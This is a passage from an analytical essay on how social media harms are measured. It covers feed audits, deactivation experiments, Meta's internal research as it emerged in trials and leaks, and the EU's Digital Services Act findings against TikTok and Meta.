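| First day | 10% | 10% |
| Second day | 53% | 14% |
| Third day | 92% | 20% |

The audit would correctly show that the app can fill a feed with dieting videos in two days. It wouldn't show that this had happened to the girl, whose feed would take nearly two weeks to fill with them, and only if she never grew bored. A few real teenagers may behave almost exactly like the test account, though, and they are the ones to worry about. The operator could count them by searching its logs for accounts with the same pattern, which outside researchers can't do.

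Milli and colleagues cite studies in which YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through their own choices, by using subscriptions and links from other sites. Before these studies, many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos. A test account that only follows recommendations would miss the routes through subscriptions and outside links.

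In other audits, real people donate copies of their feeds. In the X experiment, 784 participants ran a browser extension before the treatment and 599 ran it afterwards. It saved the first 100 posts from each person's ranked and newest-first feeds, so the researchers could compare the two. News organisations' posts appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one, and political activists' posts appeared 27% more often. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most participants didn't run it. A video app that mostly shows posts by strangers is also harder to audit this way, because it has no obvious newest-first feed for comparison.

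*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes an experiment by Twitter's staff and academics on about two million users, some of whom had a newest-first feed. Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Twitter looked for an effect that its engagement metrics couldn't show, and its researchers published the results.

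### How to read small effects

Taken at face value, these results suggest that the average harm is small. A month without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD. The payments in the 2020 phone-use experiment also improved it by 0.09 SD, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness and depression did not change significantly. The time limits improved well-being by 0.04 SD, which could have been chance. Allcott and colleagues cite a later study in which leaving Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks raised a similar index by about 0.05 SD.

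These effects are also much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Many studies had compared heavy and light users, but people who are already unhappy may use social media more. When Allcott and colleagues compared their own participants in this way, they estimated far larger effects than they had found in their experiment.

The feeds changed a great deal, and so did people's use of them, so the null results on polarisation do not look like failures to measure anything. Political opinions have many other sources, including television, family and the news, and they are hard to shift in the middle of a presidential campaign. At least one researcher had not expected larger effects. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post written when the Meta results appeared, he reports that the published ranges mostly contained his forecasts for outcomes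 such as polarisation, though he had underestimated the fall in use.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority of users. If a month without Facebook improved well-being by 0.9 SD for one user in ten and did nothing for the others, the average would be 0.09 SD. The gain for that tenth would be several times the usual benefit of psychological treatment. No study here shows such a pattern, but most were too small to find one. They also recruited adults who were willing to take part, so they can't show how a depressed 13-year-old would be affected.

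The experiments are short compared with the changes people worry about. Allcott and colleagues cite an index of American political polarisation that rose by 0.38 SD between 1996 and 2018, or about 0.017 SD a year. That is roughly 0.004 SD over three months. An experiment with a margin of error of 0.03 SD couldn't have detected such a change, even if the feed had caused all of it. The rise began years before Facebook existed, and these figures don't show that the feed contributed to it. But the null result is consistent with either no effect or a large one that builds up slowly.

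Like most A/B tests, these experiments also change the service for only a few people. In the Meta study, people with a newest-first feed still read posts by friends whose feeds were ranked. Changing the platform for everyone could have a larger or smaller effect. Well-being might even change in the opposite direction, because a pupil loses touch with her class if she alone quits an app, but not if the whole class quits.

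People's use of a platform can also keep changing after a study ends. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that people with the newest-first feed log in less and so post less, then get fewer likes and comments, which leads them to log in even less. Iyer also reports that people in the newest-first group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so a harm that disappeared from one company's figures could have appeared in another's.

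### What an operator could measure itself

Several of these measurements would take little extra work for a company that already runs A/B tests. It could show a random sample of users a post they had just seen and ask whether they wanted more like it, as Milli and colleagues did. Some companies already train models to predict the answers to such questions. A company that ranked posts by those answers would need to watch for side effects, such as people filtering out their opponents.

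Measuring well-being takes more survey answers but no new methods. As a rule of thumb, a test needs 16/δ² answers per group, where δ is the change to be detected in standard deviations, so detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 6,400 answers per group. If 1% of people respond, the operator has to ask 640,000 users in each group, which a service with 100 million users can easily do. Outside researchers had to pay participants for months to get smaller samples.

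A company could measure self-control by asking people how much they would ideally use the app and comparing their answers with its usage log. Asking them to predict their use would reveal much less. In the phone experiment, people's forecasts were only 4% too low, while overuse was 31% by the model's estimate, so most people who overused the apps knew that they would. The company could also offer firm time limits to a random group and measure how far use fell. It would have to offer the limits openly, because low uptake of a hidden setting doesn't show that people are content.

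Effects on political attitudes are harder for a company to measure, because many users wouldn't want a social network to ask about their party or keep a record of the answer. A company that tracked such effects could also be tempted to use them. Independent researchers with access to the platform may be better placed to do this work. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a related partnership, in which academics and Meta employees altered Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that it responded to the volunteers' feedback over several months.

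Surveys of current users cannot replace the deactivation experiments, because people who have never spent a month off a platform can only guess how it would feel. An operator could run such an experiment, but it would have to pay its own users to stop using its platform.

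## What internal documents, testimony and official investigations show

A company could run most of the outside researchers' surveys and experiments on its own users. Some have, but outsiders rarely learn what the companies found or which executives saw the results. Most of the public evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and regulators, and nearly all of it concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

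This evidence varies in strength. A plaintiff's court filing contains allegations, often backed by quotations the plaintiff has chosen from the company's documents. Witnesses testify under oath and the other side can challenge their evidence, but they can speak only about what they saw or heard. A jury's verdict is a finding, though an appeal court may overturn it. A preliminary finding by European regulators is a provisional view, issued before the company has formally answered.

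### The court cases

A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, or KGM, brought the first case to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors also decided the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and had failed to warn users adequately. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) goes further, reporting that the jury thought executives knew the apps were built to be addictive. The jury awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, but was not unanimous.

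Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and in July Meta filed a notice of appeal. The Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) reports that Google did the same a few days later. Even if the verdict stands, it concerns what happened to one person, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens to others.

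In a separate case, 29 states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and hiding the danger. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. It ended about a week later, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. The rest depends on whether other large social media companies adopt similar protections, according to International Business Times' *Meta Settles State Lawsuits Over Facebook, Instagram Child Addiction Claims*. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use and to stop sending them notifications during school hours. It had denied the allegations, and no jury ruled on them, but several witnesses had already testified.

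The next Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both of them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap, the only defendant left, settled in early November, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending. Hundreds of school districts are among the plaintiffs, and their federal case has made many of Meta's internal documents public.

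### Studies that Meta stopped or never began

In the autumn of 2018, Facebook staff proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, as Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. The researchers suspected that autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes could promote "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors", which might leave people feeling manipulated or dependent on Facebook and might lower their well-being. They wanted to identify and change the features responsible, and to encourage frequent use only where people got real value from it. Kleinberg and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between compulsive and valuable use in their model of moreish content.

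According to a second document, an audit could improve users' well-being, answer extreme claims in the press and head off regulation, but it might also reduce engagement. Staff were considering Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, as an outside expert. Some worried that he would suggest changes Facebook's product teams would be unwilling to make.

Meta never carried out the audit, and Duffy does not report who decided against it. The proposal shows that some employees had a plausible hypothesis and wanted to test it, but not that they were right or that anyone at the company knew the answer.

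Meta's spokesperson, Liza Crenshaw, told Duffy that the company did other research on the subject and used it to shape its parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers. In May 2019, Meta published a survey of 20,000 Facebook users. About 3% of American users reported "problematic use", meaning that they felt they lacked control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. The researchers recommended making it easier to take breaks and considering fewer notifications.

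Meta surveyed users about compulsive use and told the public how common it was. But a survey like this can't show which features cause the problem. To test autoplay, for example, the company could have turned it off for a random group of users and later asked them and a control group the same questions.

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment to measure how giving up Facebook and Instagram affected well-being. According to Dawn (2025), citing a filing by the school districts' lawyers, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta called off further work and decided internally that negative press about the company had tainted the results.

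Some employees apparently disagreed with that decision. The plaintiffs allege that staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the results were valid. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would make Meta resemble tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Meta also argues that the plaintiffs have taken its documents out of context, according to Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study*.

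If the allegation about Clegg is accurate, the findings reached one of Meta's most senior executives, and the disagreement was about whether to believe them.

Meta's objection has some merit. Participants know that they have given up Facebook, and if they have read that social media is bad for people, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. The academic deactivation studies have the same weakness. But Meta could have tested this explanation in a better study, either by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether only those who expected to feel better improved, or by measuring their sleep with a device.

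The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Whether that was misleading depends partly on whether Project Mercury included enough teenage girls to measure an effect on them. Dawn's account doesn't give the number of participants, their ages, or the size of any effect.

### What reached the executives

Meta also completed a good deal of research on young users. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes focus groups, diary studies and surveys of Instagram users, which became public in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. A 2019 presentation on an internal message board included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A slide from March 2020 summarised research in which 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made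 them feel worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies.

The first statement is stronger than a survey can support, because the girls were giving their opinion of what had caused their feelings. But no log of clicks could have provided this information. The researchers also heard from teenagers who wanted to spend less time on Instagram but felt unable to stop.

In May 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said research suggested that the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". He may have meant the average effect, which is also small in most outside experiments, while his researchers were describing effects on a minority of teenagers. Their presentation, posted on a message board, shows what they believed but doesn't prove that Mosseri had read it.

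Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later worked for Instagram as a consultant, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he had warned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as well as Mosseri and two other senior executives, of his findings. According to the internal survey he cited, 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week, and one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in that time. Béjar said he emailed such data to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and never received a reply. Meta says it remains confident in its record of protecting teenagers online.

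For another study, Project MYST, Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. They found that common parental controls, such as time limits, made little measurable difference to teenagers' compulsive use. Meta never published the results. Mosseri testified in Los Angeles that he could remember nothing about the project except its name, though court documents suggested that he had approved it. If the researchers only compared families with and without controls, they could have missed a real benefit, because parents may set limits when a child is already using an app compulsively.

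The best-documented dispute about what an executive saw concerns a presentation that Instagram's staff prepared for Mosseri in July 2023. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, a draft reported that the share of teenagers who saw content related to suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was 2.5 times the share of adults, and that teenagers viewed content Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them at 1.5 times the adult rate. These ratios don't show how many teenagers were affected. The first would be 2.5 whether 5 in 1,000 teenagers and 2 in 1,000 adults saw such posts, or 50% of teenagers and 20% of adults did. But the figures did show that the content reached teenagers disproportionately, which engagement totals would not.

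A company lawyer told the staff to remove the figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information", according to messages that jurors saw in Oakland. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* reports that the messages mentioned his "litigation exposure".

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he was surprised because nobody had told him to hide data from leadership before. But he said that the figures remained in reports linked from the presentation, and that he was eventually allowed to give them to Instagram's leaders "vocally". Under questioning by Meta's lawyer, he described the presentation as the catalyst for Instagram's teen accounts, which have stricter default settings. Mosseri testified that the lawyer's instruction was "news to me" and that he did not encourage his team to hide anything. He understood that lawyers reviewed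 such documents for accuracy and legal compliance.

The designers and the lawyer therefore knew the figures. Mosseri had access to them through the links and may have heard them, but this testimony doesn't establish that he did. If he heard them, the lawyer's instruction mainly changed the written record; otherwise, the head of Instagram knew less about what teenagers were seeing than the people who designed his slides. A court may never be able to tell which happened, because spoken figures leave little trace.

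### Changes that would have reduced engagement

Sometimes the people in charge did have the relevant information. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that prompted comments and shares between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions". The metric could not distinguish friendly exchanges from angry ones. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, using Haugen's documents, that staff had warned the change rewarded outrage. Zuckerberg was reportedly reluctant to apply one proposed fix across the feed if it would noticeably reduce those interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that these had been growing since before the company existed.

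Instagram introduced its "Take a Break" tool in 2021 to suggest a pause to people who had been using the app for a certain time, but users had to turn it on. NPR reported that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used it at one point. Engadget describes the same percentage as a share of all Instagram users, and Fogu repeatedly said he was unsure whether it was accurate. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team, said that 0.165% of teenagers at first chose to take a ten-minute break, and that this later rose to 0.2%.

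Around the time of the launch, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of people who used the feature kept it on. Both this and the 1.8% figure can be true. If 180 of 10,000 teenagers turned on the reminders and 165 kept them on, the retention rate would be 92%. Readers of the blog post could not have known how few teenagers used the reminders, and Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure.

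Volichenko testified that his team had asked to turn the tool on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are much more likely to use a feature they have to opt out of. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people used Meta's products. ETV Bharat's *Instagram Chief Takes Stand In A Trial Pitting Meta Against States* (2026) also reports that he said he was told the well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits.

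Suppose that turning on the reminders for everyone would have cut teenagers' use by five minutes a day. A teenager who had wanted to stop earlier would benefit from that drop, but an engagement dashboard would count it as a loss. Even if an A/B test measured the drop perfectly, the people approving the change would still have to decide how much a teenager's time was worth to the company.

This explanation comes from one former employee, who left because he felt the company did not share his values. Mosseri objected to the focus on a single feature and said that Meta had introduced many others. He conceded that the reminders had helped much less than Instagram had hoped, and said he wished the company had fixed the tool sooner. Meta made the tool the default for teenagers in late 2024, which in Mosseri's view made the early figures "entirely moot". The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta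 made this change after the states had sued.

### Reasons not to look

A company that studies possible harm may produce evidence for people who later sue it. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had known of possible harm to minors. After that verdict, a lawyer might well advise a client to be careful about what its researchers write down.

Some of Meta's lawyers appear to have given advice of this kind. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes court documents about a planned study of young people's social and emotional health, also with the University of Chicago. Researchers complained that the legal department was trying to block or redesign the study. They asked whether lawyers would approve it if it included only questions about positive outcomes, or if it were not specifically about Facebook and Instagram. They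 also asked whether it was true that lawyers would not approve "a longitudinal study of any kind", one that follows the same people over time.

O'Connor, who studies how technology companies influence science, argues that such choices can decide the result before anyone collects data. A survey that asks only about benefits can't find harm, and a short study is less likely to find a slow change. The quotations come from the researchers, though, so they are better evidence of what the researchers thought the lawyers wanted than of what the lawyers had decided. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) also reports from these documents that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health.

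A company could have a financial reason to avoid a study without wanting to harm anyone. In an invented example, a feature has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a study would reveal any harm. If the study finds harm, the company must either spend $100 million to fix the feature or pay the same amount in damages when the results come out in court. If it never runs the study, it may still have to pay, but only $30 million, because nobody can prove that it knew.

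| | Feature is harmless | Feature is harmful | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the study | $0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Don't run it | $0 | $30 million | $15 million |

The company saves $35 million on average by not looking for harm, but its users lose the chance of a fix. If the harm drove customers away, the company would gain by finding it early, as Google did when it studied ads blindness. Negligence law also weakens the incentive not to look, because a court can hold a company responsible for what it should have known.

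### Documents that lawyers choose

Plaintiffs' lawyers search a company's records for whatever helps their case, and Mosseri has a fair point when he complains that lawyers and reporters take "small bits from much larger documents". If 50 of a company's 10,000 employees think its product is harmful, their messages can fill a day in court. Jurors in Los Angeles heard that one Meta employee had compared Instagram to a drug and the staff to "pushers". The remark may have been sincere, but it doesn't measure harm, and a completed survey or a record of a decision is better evidence.

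Companies also choose which research to publish. Meta could publish its 2019 survey and leave Project MYST unpublished. It can also withhold some communications with its lawyers under attorney-client privilege. *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered Meta in September 2026 to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the District of Columbia's highest court let stand orders requiring Meta to disclose some communications about its research on young users' well-being. Further releases could make the company look better or worse.

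The documents can't show whether Meta is worse than its competitors. Meta employed researchers who studied whether its products were harmful, and a former employee leaked their findings. A company that had never surveyed its users would have had much less to leak, even if its products did as much harm.

The documents show that people inside the company saw or suspected some harm. This differs from being unaware of harm because of a badly chosen metric or a short A/B test. Better measurement would have helped with the 2018 audit, because nobody yet knew which features were responsible. It would have done little for Take a Break, because the team already knew how few teenagers used the tool and how to change that.

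### A duty to find out

In the European Union, the largest platforms can break the law by failing to investigate a risk, even if no one proves they knew about the harm. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires them to assess "systemic risks" diligently, including risks to users' well-being. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that they must consider whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks. Under Article 35, they must then reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

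If a video app might fill a teenager's feed with dieting videos, Article 34 would require the operator to examine how its recommender could lead from one such video to a long run of them. Article 35 would require the operator to take effective measures to shorten those runs. In the invented example above, the study would become the cheaper choice if a fine added more than $35 million to the average cost of not looking. Real fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

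The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued its first preliminary finding about addictive design on 6 February 2026, on TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The company had also disregarded indicators of such harm, according to Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*. PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that investigators were concerned about how much minors used the app at night and how often people reopened it.

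TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, again concluding that the company's risk assessment was inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Radio Svoboda's Ukrainian-language report, *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*, the Commission believes that Meta ignored available data on how long minors spent on its apps at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as short videos might lead to compulsive use.

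If the Commission is right, Meta already had data on these night-time visits and left it out of the assessment that was supposed to identify the risk. The data would have given Meta a reason to ask those teenagers how they were sleeping, though it wouldn't prove on its own that the visits harmed anyone.

The Commission also considers Meta's existing protections ineffective. It says the time-management tools now on by default for teenagers are easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. If the default reminders hardly reduce the time teenagers spend on Instagram, then turning on Take a Break by default earlier might have done little to reduce engagement or to help teenagers.

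Meta disagrees with the findings. Its spokesman, Ben Walters, said they did not properly account for the significant steps it had taken to protect teenagers, such as Instagram's teen accounts. The Commission thinks Meta should go further by turning off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, introducing effective breaks and making its recommendations less dependent on engagement, as Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Commission's position "contestable".

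### What TikTok's own assessment measured

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 is the one most closely related to feedback loops. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which TikTok recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission thinks this can harm people, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it.

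In its 2025 risk report, which Isola examines, TikTok calls such runs of videos "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows its rules. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes.

But TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included excessive use and social comparison. It rated the risk medium-high before accounting for its protections and medium after. Isola finds little information in the report about how TikTok examined what happens after someone watches a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. The company also does not disclose how much repetition its dispersion models allow.

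TikTok supported the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether the models work.

In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, each watches 100 videos a day. For 99 of them, two of the videos are about dieting. For the other, 80 are. If a dispersion model cuts her total from 80 to 10, it has done what it was built to do, but TikTok will have removed as many videos as before. The average across all 100 teenagers falls only from 2.8 dieting videos to 2.1. To see the improvement, TikTok would have to count how many users get long runs of such videos and how long the runs last, which it could do with its ordinary logs.

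All three findings were still preliminary in early November 2026. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing before it makes a final decision. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that, judging by an earlier case, the process could take a year or more.
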